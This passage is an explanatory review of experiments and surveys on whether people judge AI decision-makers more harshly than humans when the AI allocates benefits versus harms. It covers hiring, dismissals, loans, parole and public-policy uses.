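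The choice may also be weaker evidence about attitudes to algorithms than it seems. Participants chose between the pooled opinion of several hundred people and the opinion of one stranger, and many might have preferred the pooled opinion even if a human had reported it. Chugunova and Luhan found no link between participants' attitude to risk and their choice, which is slight evidence against the idea that they were avoiding one person's whims. Redistribution also combines benefit and harm, because every token that one partner gains comes from the other.

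### Discretion and favouritism

People may want a human who can make an exception. In two laboratory experiments in early 2020, pairs of students earned a joint budget by moving sliders. Other participants had proposed rules for dividing the money, such as equal shares or payment by merit, and a lottery picked one. The students who had earned the money didn't know which rule had won, but they could pay 10 cents to choose whether a human or a computer would apply it.

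In the first experiment, the human could replace the rule after seeing what each student had earned. Of the 60 students, 55% paid for the human and 18% for the computer, while the rest paid for neither. In the second, the human would lose their entire fee by changing the rule. Of the 58 students, only 14% paid for the human, 19% for the computer and 67% for neither. Most students apparently did not object to the computer itself when the human was just as tied to the rule. The samples were small, though, and few of the humans who were free to change the rule did so.

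This may help explain the opposite result in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment. Their algorithm used people's judgments about the particular earnings in each case, whereas the computer in the slider experiment applied one rule to every pair. People may be more willing to accept an allocator that can respond to the details of a case, whether or not it is human. Unlike either of these algorithms, current AI systems can consider a written explanation of why someone's work suffered, so the slider result may not apply to them.

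Discretion also lets a human favour some people over others. In online research published in 2022, people imagined applying for a job and said an AI would be more impartial than a human resources manager. About 77% still preferred the manager. They also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job, so they may not have wanted an impartial judge.

A second study in the same research asked 369 people to choose between a biased human and an unbiased AI for decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. They chose the human 63% of the time when the human's bias favoured them and 19% of the time when it was against them. When they didn't know which way the bias would go, they chose the AI 63% of the time. The bias had a similar effect in all four situations, even though layoffs allocate a harm and the others allocate benefits.

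Weaker hints of bias did not lead most participants to prefer the AI. In a third study, participants imagined that people in their profession either respected them or looked down on them. Among those who imagined being looked down on, 41% preferred the AI as their interviewer, compared with 19% of those who imagined being respected. So people can prefer an AI when they know a human is prejudiced, but merely suspecting prejudice may only weaken their preference for humans.

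### Leaving a decision about other people to AI

The evidence on delegation also conflicts. Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, found that participants were reluctant to delegate tasks affecting third parties to a machine, and that impartial observers were critical of such delegation. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes the finding more specifically as a reluctance to use machines when the decision could cost other people money. Gogoll and Uhl could not explain the reluctance by a lack of trust in the machine or a belief that it would be less useful. They suggest that people may object to the use of machines in moral matters, but ruling out other explanations does not establish this one.

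In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) found the opposite in two experiments with a total of 5,639 participants. Participants chose between a $5 donation to buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation to provide vitamin A for seven children. They could make the choice themselves or delegate it, some only to an AI and others only to another participant. The researchers paid out one donation for every ten participants, so the decision could have real consequences.

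The first experiment also used loss framing. Half of the 800 participants decided which charity would receive a donation, and the other half decided which of two donation vouchers the researchers would destroy. The table shows the percentage who delegated.

| | Choosing who receives | Choosing what to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Could delegate to an AI | 17.7% | 16.2% |
| Could delegate to a human | 4.5% | 9.0% |
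| AI's advantage (percentage points) | 13.2 | 7.3 |

People delegated to the AI more often than to a human under both descriptions. The gap was about 6 percentage points smaller for losses, as it would be if people penalized AI more for harm. However, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.093), and most of it came from people delegating more often to a human, while their willingness to use the AI barely changed. The final outcomes were the same in both versions, so the experiment did not test whether people would let an AI impose an additional harm.

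Participants in larger samples from Germany and the United States again delegated more often to an AI (27.8%) than to a human (18.3%). They saw only the version about giving. However, the human delegate was just another participant, and more people might have delegated to a charity expert. Most participants also kept the decision for themselves.

Some delegators may have wanted to escape responsibility. When the donation was real, 29.7% delegated to the AI, compared with 25.9% when it was hypothetical. Participants who could use the AI also rated its ability slightly higher when the decision was real. Hüholt and Szech think people may persuade themselves that an AI is competent because this makes it easier to hand over a difficult choice.

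The two sets of experiments were published eight years apart, and people became much more familiar with AI in that time. But the experiments also used different tasks and alternatives, so changed attitudes may explain little of the difference in results.

### How large is the penalty for benefits?

The penalty was about 18% of the rating scale's range in Bigman and Gray's study of the successful operation, and about 4% in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment. The comparison is rough, partly because participants in the first study rated whether a machine should decide at all, while those in the second rated decisions they had already seen. People might object to an AI having the job but find little wrong with how it divides the money.

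How people judge an algorithm also depends on the alternative, which need not be a human. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked parents to compare algorithms for allocating scarce school resources with administrative rules, lotteries, petitions and professional judgment. Someone could prefer a trusted teacher to an algorithm and still prefer the algorithm to a lottery.

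People probably judge AI only slightly more harshly than a human for allocating ordinary benefits, and this penalty can disappear or reverse when the human is biased or has no more discretion than the machine. The large penalties come mainly from hypothetical emergencies and other serious risks, where the decision is frightening even if the outcome is good. Researchers therefore can't subtract the penalty for benefits in one experiment from the penalty for dismissals in another.

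## How do people react when an AI decides for or against them?

People who receive a decision don't usually hold an AI to a stricter standard when the news is bad. In the main experiments that varied both the decision-maker and the outcome, people rated the AI more favorably relative to a human after bad news than after good news. Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that people thought bad news was less fair from an AI than from a human, but neither tested good news, so they can't show whether people judge AI more harshly for harms than for benefits.

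### Accepted or rejected by an algorithm

In most of their ten studies, Yalcin and colleagues asked people to rate a company after an algorithm or an employee had accepted or rejected their application, such as for a loan or a membership. Accepted applicants rated the company lower if an algorithm had made the decision than if an employee had. This difference was smaller among rejected applicants, so people penalized the company more for using an algorithm when the decision was in their favor.

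Managers expected the opposite. *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes interviews and surveys of managers from different industries. Most thought customers would mind a rejection more if it came from an algorithm, but would react to an acceptance in much the same way whether an algorithm or a person made the decision. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that companies often hesitate to use algorithms because they worry about how customers will react when things go wrong.

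The researchers explain the result by how people account for their successes and failures. People like to credit a success, such as an approved loan, to their own qualities. This is easier if a loan officer made the decision, because people think a human can recognise what is special about them, while an algorithm reduces them to numbers. The applicant therefore feels less flattered by an algorithm's approval, and less warmly towards the bank.

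A rejection threatens the applicant's self-worth, so they look for someone or something else to blame. They can tell themselves that the loan officer was biased or that the algorithm ignored their individual circumstances. Both excuses are easy to make, so rejected applicants think about equally badly of the bank whether a loan officer or an algorithm made the decision.

This explanation fits a study in which participants applied to a country club and were all accepted. They felt better about the club if a person named Sam had reviewed their application than if a plain algorithm had. But when the algorithm had Sam's name and a cartoon face, they felt about as good about the club as they did with the human reviewer. The result doesn't prove the explanation, since people might just like a friendly face. Puntoni also points out that applicants could have drawn the opposite conclusion about themselves,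 because approval from a supposedly objective algorithm might be better evidence that they deserved to get in.

Having an employee monitor the algorithm did little to improve reactions to being accepted. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2022), customers also assumed that a human had made the decision if the company didn't say who had. Many real recipients of automated decisions may react as they would to a human's decision because nobody has told them about the algorithm.

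Participants in these studies rated the company, and liking a company is different from thinking its decision was fair. Most of these rejections also left the applicants no worse off than before they applied.

### Losing a bonus or a job

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with a total of 2,794 participants. The experiments measured perceived fairness directly, and one of the decisions they covered was a dismissal. In Study 1, students imagined being interns in a dispute with another intern over who deserved credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Either a manager with ten years' experience or an AI trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Study 2 gave American adults a similar dispute between colleagues over a bonus. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was.

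| | Study 1: credit and job offer | Study 2: bonus |
|---|---|---|
| AI penalty when participants won | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.31 (not significant) |
| AI penalty when participants lost | −0.72 | −0.53 |
| Extra penalty for losing | −0.95 | −0.84 |
| Manager's drop in fairness from winning to losing | 1.84 | 2.35 |
| AI's drop in fairness from winning to losing | 0.89 | 1.51 |

Participants who lost rated both decision-makers as less fair than participants who won did, but the manager's rating dropped much more. Those who lost rated the AI significantly fairer than the manager. Those who won rated the manager slightly fairer, but this difference could easily have been chance. The manager's larger drop was statistically significant in both studies. A floor on the scale can't explain the AI's smaller drop, since the manager's ratings fell below the AI's.

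Choi and Chao then tested a punishment. Participants took the role of an employee at a transport company who had caused an accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. A manager or an AI let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. The researchers ran this experiment first with 248 Americans, then with 638 people from other countries, mostly in Europe and Africa. They published their plan for the second experiment in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

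In both experiments, participants who were dismissed saw the AI as fairer than the manager, and this made them more willing to accept the dismissal and somewhat more committed to the company. (Researchers call this an indirect effect, because the decision-maker affects acceptance through perceived fairness.) A dismissal is clearly a harm, so this is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that people judge AI more harshly for allocating harms than for allocating benefits.

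The AI had no such advantage for the suspension. In the second experiment, it fared worse relative to the manager for the suspension than for either of the other outcomes, although the effect for the suspension alone was not significant. This doesn't fit well with Choi and Chao's explanation that bad news makes people examine the decision-maker more closely, since a three-month suspension is clearly bad news. Perhaps participants felt that someone who had crashed while speeding was lucky to keep their job, but the experiments didn't test this.

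Choi and Chao excluded 353 of the 3,147 people they recruited (27% in Study 1), mostly because they couldn't summarise the scenario or remember who had made the decision. People who forget whether an AI or a manager decided probably don't care much about the difference, so excluding them could make the effect look larger than it would be among everyone. The exclusions could also distort the comparison if people in one group forgot more often than people in another.

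The results differ in one respect from those of Yalcin and colleagues, who found that whether a human or an algorithm decided mattered mainly for acceptances. Choi and Chao suggest that this is because the applicants in the earlier research hoped to gain something new, while the employees in their own scenarios could lose a position they already had. But no experiment has varied only this, and missing out on a bonus could count as either a loss or a missed gain. The difference might also come from what the studies measured, since a human's approval could make someone like a company more without making the approval seem any fairer.

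### Unemotional machines and weak intentions

Choi and Chao argue that people who get what they want have little reason to question the decision, because they already believe they deserved it. People who lose want to know whether the decision-maker treated them properly. Many assume that emotions bias human judgment and that an AI has no emotions, so they see the AI as more impartial. They may also find it harder to imagine that the AI would have decided differently on another day.

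Study 4 supported part of this explanation. Participants who received bad news from an AI rated the decision-maker as less emotional than did participants who received the same news from a research assistant, and those who saw the decision-maker as less emotional also tended to see it as fairer. Ratings of the AI's objectivity also helped explain the difference in fairness. But participants gave all these ratings at the same time, so the experiment can't show that the belief about emotions came first.

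People may also care about the decision-maker's intentions. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, summarise research in which consumers gave an AI less credit than a human for treating them well, and resisted less when it treated them badly. In the journal version, *Bad News?* (2023), when an offer of a product or service was worse than expected, consumers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI rather than a human. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more positively to a human.

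Suppose a customer expects a repair to cost £100. The customer may think a mechanic who quotes £130 is greedy and one who quotes £80 is kind, but is less likely to see greed or kindness in a quote from an AI. Garvey and his co-authors found that consumers perceived weaker intentions behind an AI's offers, so they reacted less negatively when an offer was worse than expected and less positively when it was better.

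In all three sets of experiments, an AI does relatively better with bad news, but the findings differ on where this difference appears and what explains it.

| | Good news from an AI rather than a human | Bad news from an AI rather than a human | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yalcin and colleagues | Less positive reaction | Smaller difference | A human's approval is more flattering |
| Choi and Chao | No reliable difference | AI seems fairer | An AI seems unemotional |
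| Garvey and colleagues | Less positive reaction | Less negative reaction | An AI seems to have weaker intentions |

All three explanations could be partly right. A rejected application or a lost dispute reflects on the person, while a high price usually doesn't, so flattery and self-worth can't explain much of Garvey and colleagues' result. The consumers in that study could also turn down the offer. Someone who has lost their job has no such choice, and may care less about whether anyone meant to harm them.

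The explanations predict different reactions to an AI that seems more human. If flattery explains how people react, giving the AI a human name should make an approval more welcome but make little difference to a refusal. If the AI's lack of emotion or intention explains it, the name should make a refusal harder to accept. A company could exploit this by using a friendly character to announce approvals and a plain machine to announce refusals. Choi and Chao also suggest that an AI could lose its advantage if it delivered bad news with apparent empathy, because people would no longer see it as unemotional. This matters more now that many chatbots write in a warm, conversational style.

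### When the consequences are real

Most of these results come from imagined situations, but in Study 4, Choi and Chao gave 218 students a small but real setback. The students practised clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen, and expected an AI or a research assistant to assess their performance. Whatever their score, they learned that it was unsatisfactory and that they had to complete five more practice rounds before the final one.

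The students thought the AI was fairer than the research assistant. Those who thought their decision-maker was fairer tended to score higher in the final round, after adjusting for their first score. Choi and Chao conclude that perceived fairness led students to try harder. But students rated fairness after the final round, so doing well may have made them feel more generous towards the decision-maker that had made them practise. Everyone received bad news, so the experiment can't show how students would have judged the AI if it had given them good news.

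A larger field experiment produced a less encouraging result for AI. In February 2023, researchers surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and offered them one of two further tasks. One paid $1 for cataloguing texts. The other paid $3 for rating comments and supposedly suited people good at seeing the bigger picture, so both money and pride gave workers a reason to prefer it. Three days later, the researchers told the workers which task they had got and whether an algorithm or a member of staff had chosen it. In fact, the researchers had assigned the tasks at random, and the work was the same in both cases.

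Workers were less satisfied with their assignment if they thought an algorithm had made it. They also put less effort into the task, and there was weaker evidence that they made more mistakes. This conflicts with Study 4, where the AI's greater perceived fairness was associated with better performance. Some of the difference might be because the workers took part for money and the students for course credit. The overall drop in satisfaction doesn't show whether workers objected more to the algorithm when they were denied the better task than when they got it.

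The workers' complaints fit the idea that people can find an excuse for rejection whoever makes the decision. One worker objected that an algorithm didn't know them personally, and another that Danielle, the staff member, had no idea who they were. Of all the workers, 36% chose to comment on the decision, and about three-quarters of those had not been given the task they wanted.

Several days later, 1,502 workers answered what looked like an unrelated survey about algorithms in public policy. Neither a good nor a bad experience with the algorithm had changed their views on whether governments should use such systems. So a person's anger at one decision may have little effect on their views about public policy. The timing matters, though, because ChatGPT had just come out and only 15% of the participants were familiar with it.

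In another experiment, people who broke a rule could choose who would punish them. In each group of five, four players received 200 points each and decided how many to put into a common fund, which paid each of the four half of the total. The rule was to contribute everything. If all four did so, each finished with 400 points. A player who kept 100 points while the others followed the rule would have 450, or 355 after a 95-point penalty.

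Rule breakers could accept a penalty from a computer or from the fifth player, who acted as an observer. In the first version of the game, both had to use the same published table of penalties. In the second, each offence had two possible penalties, such as 95 or 150 points for keeping back 100. The computer picked one at random, while the observer could decide which to impose. In the third, players didn't know how large the penalty would be.

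Rule breakers preferred the computer when they were uncertain about the penalty and had broken the rule by a lot. They may have expected an observer to be harsher towards a serious offender. But the computer followed a table or chose at random, so their choice is weak evidence of whether they would trust an AI to judge how badly they had behaved.

Players generally rated the computer's penalties and the observer's as equally fair. But when the observer could have imposed the larger penalty and chose the smaller one, players thought it was fairer than the same penalty from the computer. They did not rate the observer significantly lower for choosing the larger one. Like Yalcin and colleagues' accepted applicants, players gave the human more credit for treating them well. However, the players had picked their own punisher, so those who rated the computer may already have been more comfortable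 with it.

The stakes were low in all three experiments. The worst outcomes were a few minutes of extra clicking, a job that paid $2 less and a penalty worth less than €10. The experiments therefore don't show that people would find a real dismissal by an AI fairer than one by a manager.

### Two newer experiments that favour the human

*Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025) asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager. The imagined experience was unpleasant, with questions that felt too personal, and ended in a rejection email. For half of the participants, a chatbot conducted the interview and chose who advanced to the next round, while a human recruiter did both for the rest. Half of each group also received an explanation that the leading candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience.

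In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026) gave 250 Chinese pupils aged about 13 a story in which they scored 6 out of 10 for their maths homework. Either their usual teacher or an AI had marked it. Some versions explained that they had lost four points for skipping steps in their working. The table shows how participants in the two experiments rated the fairness of the decisions, on scales from 1 to 5.

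| | AI | Human | AI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job rejection without an explanation | 1.86 | 2.18 | 0.32 |
| Job rejection with an explanation | 2.18 | 2.23 | 0.05 |
| Poor mark without an explanation | 2.86 | 3.17 | 0.31 |
| Poor mark with an explanation | 3.11 | 3.99 | 0.88 |

People in both experiments thought the AI was less fair, which contradicts Choi and Chao's result. Giving the job applicants an explanation almost removed the difference in how fair they thought the outcome was. Malin and colleagues also asked how fair the process was, and the AI penalty on that rating fell from 0.42 to 0.22, though the drop could have been due to chance.

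The conflict may arise because Choi and Chao told participants a good deal about how the decision-maker worked. In most of their scenarios, the AI considered similar past cases, the employee's previous behaviour and company policy. A person who knows this has some idea of why they lost, even without a formal explanation. The applicants whom a chatbot rejected without explanation had much less information.

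The chatbot also interviewed people and asked intrusive questions. Choi and Chao warn that an AI's lack of emotion may stop being an advantage when it has to talk to people before deciding. Some of the Austrian participants may have objected more to the interview than to a machine making the final decision.

Among the pupils, by contrast, explanations almost tripled the AI penalty, because they raised the teacher's rating much more than the AI's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pupils trust teachers they see every day and read a teacher's explanation as a sign of personal care.

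This is difficult to confirm because the researchers assigned one whole class to each of the four versions of the story. The classes had similar backgrounds and attitudes beforehand, but with only one class per version, nobody can separate the effect of the story from the effect of the class. For example, if the class that read about the teacher's explanation happened to get on especially well with its maths teacher, the results would look much the same. The Austrian experiment is stronger evidence because it assigned each person at random.

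Zhang and colleagues expect the gap between teacher and AI to shrink when pupils receive a high mark. If so, pupils would penalize the AI more for bad news than for good, the reverse of what Yalcin and colleagues found with customers. The experiment didn't test this, because every pupil got the same disappointing mark. The two newer experiments weaken the claim that people think bad news is fairer from an AI than from a human, but they don't show whether people penalize AI more for bad news than for good.

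### Believing that the AI is neutral

People may take bad news better from an AI partly because they mistakenly believe it is impartial. An AI trained on managers' past decisions can learn their prejudices. In Study 5, Choi and Chao tested how people react when they are told this. All 1,092 participants imagined a workplace dispute in which they were denied a bonus. A manager made the decision for one group, and an AI made it for another. The third group had the same AI but also read that such systems can learn to copy biased human decisions.

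Participants again rated the AI as fairer than the manager, unless they had read the warning. Going by the published figures, the AI's advantage was about 0.29 points without the warning and 0.16 with it. The warning may have roughly halved the advantage, but the difference between the two AI groups was small enough to be due to chance. Choi and Chao also acknowledge that participants may have kept some of their initial belief that the AI was fair.

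Even without a warning, the AI's fairness advantage in Study 5 was smaller than the 0.53 points in Study 2, which also involved a bonus. In Study 2, the AI had learned from ten years of personnel data and the manager had ten years of experience, whereas in Study 5 both relied on the same company manuals. The AI may have seemed fairer in Study 2 partly because participants thought it knew more, but the two studies' participants also came from different countries.

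Choi and Chao worry that people may readily accept a discriminatory decision because a machine made it. Someone who thinks the AI is impartial has less reason to appeal, even if it has treated them as a prejudiced manager would. The fact that few people resist an AI's refusals is therefore poor evidence that the refusals are fair.

Companies could also use this belief deliberately. In WXYZ's *Chatbots better than humans for delivering bad news study finds*, Garvey warns consumers that a person probably set up the algorithm and is ultimately responsible for the offer. According to the report, companies may start using chatbots to deliver dismissals and poor performance reviews as they learn that people take bad news better from an AI. An employee might then accept a decision as impartial even though a manager chose the criteria behind it.

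## Do citizens accept AI more readily for giving help than for imposing penalties?

Citizens in the United States are more willing to let AI decide who gets help than who gets punished. This is some of the best evidence that people hold AI to a stricter standard for allocating harms. But most of the studies compare one use of AI with another, so part of the difference may reflect how people feel about punishment, whoever imposes it. Studies that also cover human decision-makers provide much weaker evidence that people object to punishment more when AI imposes it.

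### Assisting and sanctioning

*When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, by the political scientist Shir Raviv, describes experiments within a national US survey. Participants were more likely to accept algorithms in decisions meant to assist people than in decisions meant to sanction them. They were also more accepting when the algorithm drew conclusions about groups rather than individuals. Both patterns held across policy areas. According to Columbia's Data Science Institute, where Raviv was a postdoctoral researcher, Americans strongly oppose relying on AI for decisions about punishment.

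These two distinctions are easy to confuse, because most punishments fall on individuals while some kinds of help go to whole neighbourhoods. *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023), the published plan for the field experiment with Mechanical Turk workers, therefore lists eight decisions that vary in both ways. The table sorts them in the most natural way.

| | About individuals | About groups or places |
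|---|---|---|
| Assisting | Food stamps, immigrant visas | Street lighting, homeless shelters |
| Sanctioning | Parole, restraining orders | Police patrols, enforcement against illegal building |

In February 2023, before receiving a task, the workers said how strongly they supported or opposed using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for various public decisions. They generally opposed this and were most wary of algorithms that would sanction people. They were more open to algorithms that would assist people, particularly when the decision concerned a group, but even then few strongly supported the idea.

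The phrase "instead of a human" makes this stronger evidence than a question about AI alone, because it calls for a comparison. If the workers took the question literally, they preferred humans more strongly when the decision was a sanction. But people often answer a simpler question than the one they were asked, and some workers may just have reported how uneasy each decision made them feel.

Most of the sanctions also involve crime or the police, while the decisions that assist people mainly concern welfare and public services. The workers might have objected to an algorithm in criminal justice even if it could only release people early. A better test would stay within one programme, for example by asking some citizens about an algorithm that awards food stamps and others about one that withdraws them. Some of the decisions are also hard to classify as help or penalties. Parole benefits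 the prisoner who gets it, and a restraining order protects one person by restricting another.

Judging individuals calls for more care than judging groups. An algorithm can overestimate one household's need for help and underestimate the next one's, and still be about right for the whole district, but the second household goes without help it needs. Human officials make the same kind of error, so this justifies a stricter standard for AI only if people think algorithms are worse at noticing what is unusual about a case.

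Citizens' views on these questions can change. The workers who read experts' mostly positive comments about AI were slightly more supportive of algorithms several days later than those who had read about fashion. In another survey experiment, which covered tax, welfare and law enforcement, information about gains in efficiency increased citizens' trust but made them feel they had less control. Emphasising the long-term risks sharply reduced both trust and the feeling of control.

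### A different ranking in Europe

A survey in Estonia, Germany and Sweden produced a ranking that doesn't fit the American pattern. In *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) described three imaginary systems to about 4,500 people in autumn 2021. The first used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into groups that received different training and support. The second estimated the risk that a child would suffer harm at home, and a high score could lead to a visit from social workers. The third used facial recognition to pick out people for the police to stop, search and question, but it often identified the wrong person.

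After each description, respondents said how much they agreed with three statements about the system. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher scores mean more positive attitudes.

| | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Facial recognition by police | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |
| Child welfare | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |

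In all three countries, people were more positive about the police system than about the one that allocated support to job seekers. One would expect the opposite if citizens mainly objected to AI imposing burdens. However, the statements differed between systems. For instance, those about policing covered false accusations, while those about child welfare covered whether the system would be helpful. A higher score may therefore mean only that the statements were easier to agree with.

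The systems are also hard to classify as help or penalty. Sorting job seekers helps those who get the right training, but someone the system rates as a poor prospect may get less support than they need. The child welfare system protects children by sending officials into their homes, which respondents may have seen as help if they thought of the child, or as an accusation if they imagined being the parent.

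In all three countries, more educated people were more sceptical about the system for job seekers, but in Germany and Sweden they were more positive about facial recognition. Kaun and colleagues speculate that highly educated people don't expect the police to stop them by mistake. If so, citizens may tolerate a harsh use of AI because they expect other people to bear the consequences.

The survey didn't include a human decision-maker for comparison, though some respondents may have had one in mind. People who trusted institutions such as the government, the police and the courts tended to view the automated systems less positively, perhaps because they saw less reason to replace the officials.

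### What recent polls add

Polls are more recent, but they mostly compare uses of AI with each other. In July 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision in any of these areas. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI use at all.

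These figures span only nine percentage points, so the kind of decision mattered much less than the general reluctance to use AI. But all five decisions give something good to some people and refuse it to others, and none is purely a penalty. The poll might have found a larger gap if it had included fines or benefit cuts.

Parole is the closest of the five to punishment. Only 26% would let AI assist with parole decisions, compared with 34% for hiring. The gap fits Raviv's finding, but it could also arise because people fear that an AI will be too lenient and release a dangerous prisoner.

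*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding on insurance claims. This difference is similarly hard to interpret. People may have objected to the potential harm, since an insurer's refusal can leave a patient with a large bill. But a translator doesn't decide who gets what, so people may also be happier to give AI a supporting task than any power over a patient's care or money.

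The same survey suggests that citizens can be wary of AI even when its purpose is to help. For healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI and 30% were comfortable. However, a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm, so this question doesn't test attitudes to benefits alone.

The wording of a question can affect people's answers more than whether the decision is harmful. In an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 US adults, from December 2022, 55% opposed using AI in decisions about firing workers and 14% favoured it, while 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision about hiring. It seems unlikely that people object more to AI offering jobs than to AI taking them away, so they were probably reacting to the word "final", which implies that no human could correct a mistake.

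Americans have become much more familiar with AI since then, but they don't seem more confident in it. According to Rutgers, the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, while the share who were confident that AI would act in the public interest barely changed, at 46%. Older surveys may therefore reflect current attitudes better than the rapid spread of AI would suggest, although a stable average can hide large shifts within groups.

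### Choosing between a judge and an algorithm

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, compared AI with humans directly in a conjoint experiment with about 9,000 Americans. Roughly half the participants considered decisions about whether to jail defendants or release them before trial, and the rest considered decisions about bank loans. Each participant chose the better decision-maker from each of ten pairs.

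Participants saw three figures for each decision-maker. For pre-trial release, these were the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after being mistakenly released, and the percentages of white and minority defendants wrongly kept in jail. For loans, the figures covered borrowers who failed to repay and applicants who were wrongly refused. About a third of participants saw a human and an algorithm in each pair. The researchers drew the figures for both at random from the same ranges, so neither had a better record on average.

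Participants chose the human over the algorithm about 54% of the time for pre-trial release (a lead of 7.6 percentage points) and 52% of the time for loans (a lead of 4.3 points).

The human's lead was therefore 3.3 points larger when the decision could send someone to jail. But both decisions allocate harms as well as benefits, since a court can jail or release people and a bank can refuse or grant loans, so this difference is not a clean measure of the extra penalty for harm. The two situations also differ in many other ways. Courts are public institutions and banks are private companies. A mistaken release can lead to a crime against a stranger, while a bad loan mainly costs the bank money. With only two situations, nobody can tell which of these differences affected people's choices.

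Beliefs about performance are another possible explanation. Bansak and Paulson asked participants whether humans or algorithms were fairer in the real world, and which were better at keeping crime or unpaid loans down. The table shows the participants who compared humans with algorithms, grouped by their answers.

| Which do they believe is better in the real world? | Pre-trial release: share of participants | Chose the human | Loans: share of participants | Chose the human |
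|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, on both counts | 33% | 44% | 38% | 46% |
| Human, on both counts | 38% | 63% | 31% | 59% |
| One on each count | 29% | about 53% | 31% | about 53% |

People who believed algorithms performed better usually chose the algorithm, even when the decision was about jail. More people held that belief about loans than about pre-trial release. If the participants who judged pre-trial release had held the same mix of beliefs as those who judged loans, the human's lead would have been about 5.3 points instead of 7.6. Different beliefs about performance could therefore account for much of the gap between the two situations. But these beliefs may not be the original cause, because someone who already dislikes the idea of an algorithm jailing people may conclude that it is bad at the job.

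The experiment also allows a more direct test, because wrongly jailing someone is a harm and participants knew how often each decision-maker did it. A high rate of wrongful detention did not count more heavily against an algorithm than against a judge, which suggests that people did not hold algorithms to a stricter standard for harm. When participants compared a human with an algorithm, each performance figure had almost the same effect on their choices for both. When other participants compared two algorithms or two humans, wrongful detentions had slightly less effect on choices between algorithms than on choices between humans.

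The same was true of wrongly refused loans, with one exception. The rate of wrongful refusals for minority applicants mattered more to nonwhite participants than the rate of unpaid loans when they judged algorithms, and less when they judged humans. People with a personal reason to fear discrimination may be stricter about some of an algorithm's harms, but the difference was small and did not appear for pre-trial release.

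Most people would accept the algorithm if it were sufficiently better. For pre-trial release, an algorithm had to have a crime rate about 8 percentage points lower than an otherwise identical judge's to be chosen half the time. This higher legitimacy threshold reflects a preference for the human that didn't depend on how many people the algorithm wrongly jailed, so it isn't evidence of a special concern about harm.

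Support for the human also varied by party. For pre-trial release, the human led by 12.7 points among Republicans and 4.5 among Democrats. This difference may no longer exist, because the parties' relative confidence in AI has reversed. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were.

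In 2020, Californians voted on a similar question and rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic assessments of defendants' risk. A campaign costing roughly $10 million had portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. The result surprised many politicians because cash bail had long been unpopular in the state. But the vote doesn't show whether Californians would have preferred a judge's assessment of the same risk, because the alternative was a system that lets defendants pay to leave jail.

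### When an innocent claimant is refused

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer evidence on how citizens judge harmful mistakes. This survey experiment for RAND, an American research organisation, included 5,000 people chosen to represent the US population. In one scenario, a well-qualified person applied to a well-known organisation, completed a video interview and did not get the job. In the other, a state agency suspected an unemployed person of fraud and refused them benefits they were entitled to. Participants read that either an AI or human staff had assessed each case.

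Participants judged the AI more harshly than the humans for the same decisions. They thought its process was less fair, less accurate and less transparent, but did not consistently think it was more or less biased. This differs from Choi and Chao's finding that people who receive bad news see an AI as fairer than a manager, partly because it seems more objective.

Choi and Chao told participants what the AI considered, but so did Treyger and colleagues, so this information doesn't explain why their results differ. Participants in Treyger and colleagues' study still preferred the human process after reading, for instance, that the hiring system had learned from the skills and experience of successful employees, and that the fraud system looked for mismatches between a claimant's answers and the employer's records.

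A more likely reason is that participants knew that the claimant was innocent and the job applicant was well qualified. In Choi and Chao's disputes, the employee could have been in the wrong. People may give an AI credit for impartiality when they don't know who deserves to win, but be less forgiving when it makes an obvious mistake. The participants were also judging what had happened to someone else. But when the researchers later asked them to imagine being in that person's position, they were slightly more likely to say they would take legal action against an AI's decision than against a human's.

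Non-Hispanic white participants generally penalized the AI more than other participants did for unfairness, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. Some members of minorities may have had worse experiences with human officials, which would make the human process less attractive to them. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but its results show why researchers shouldn't assume that the groups most at risk from a faulty algorithm will object to it most.

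Treyger and colleagues made every outcome bad because they wanted to know how people would judge decisions that might end up in court. Their results show that people judged AI more harshly than humans for harms, but not whether the difference would be smaller for benefits.

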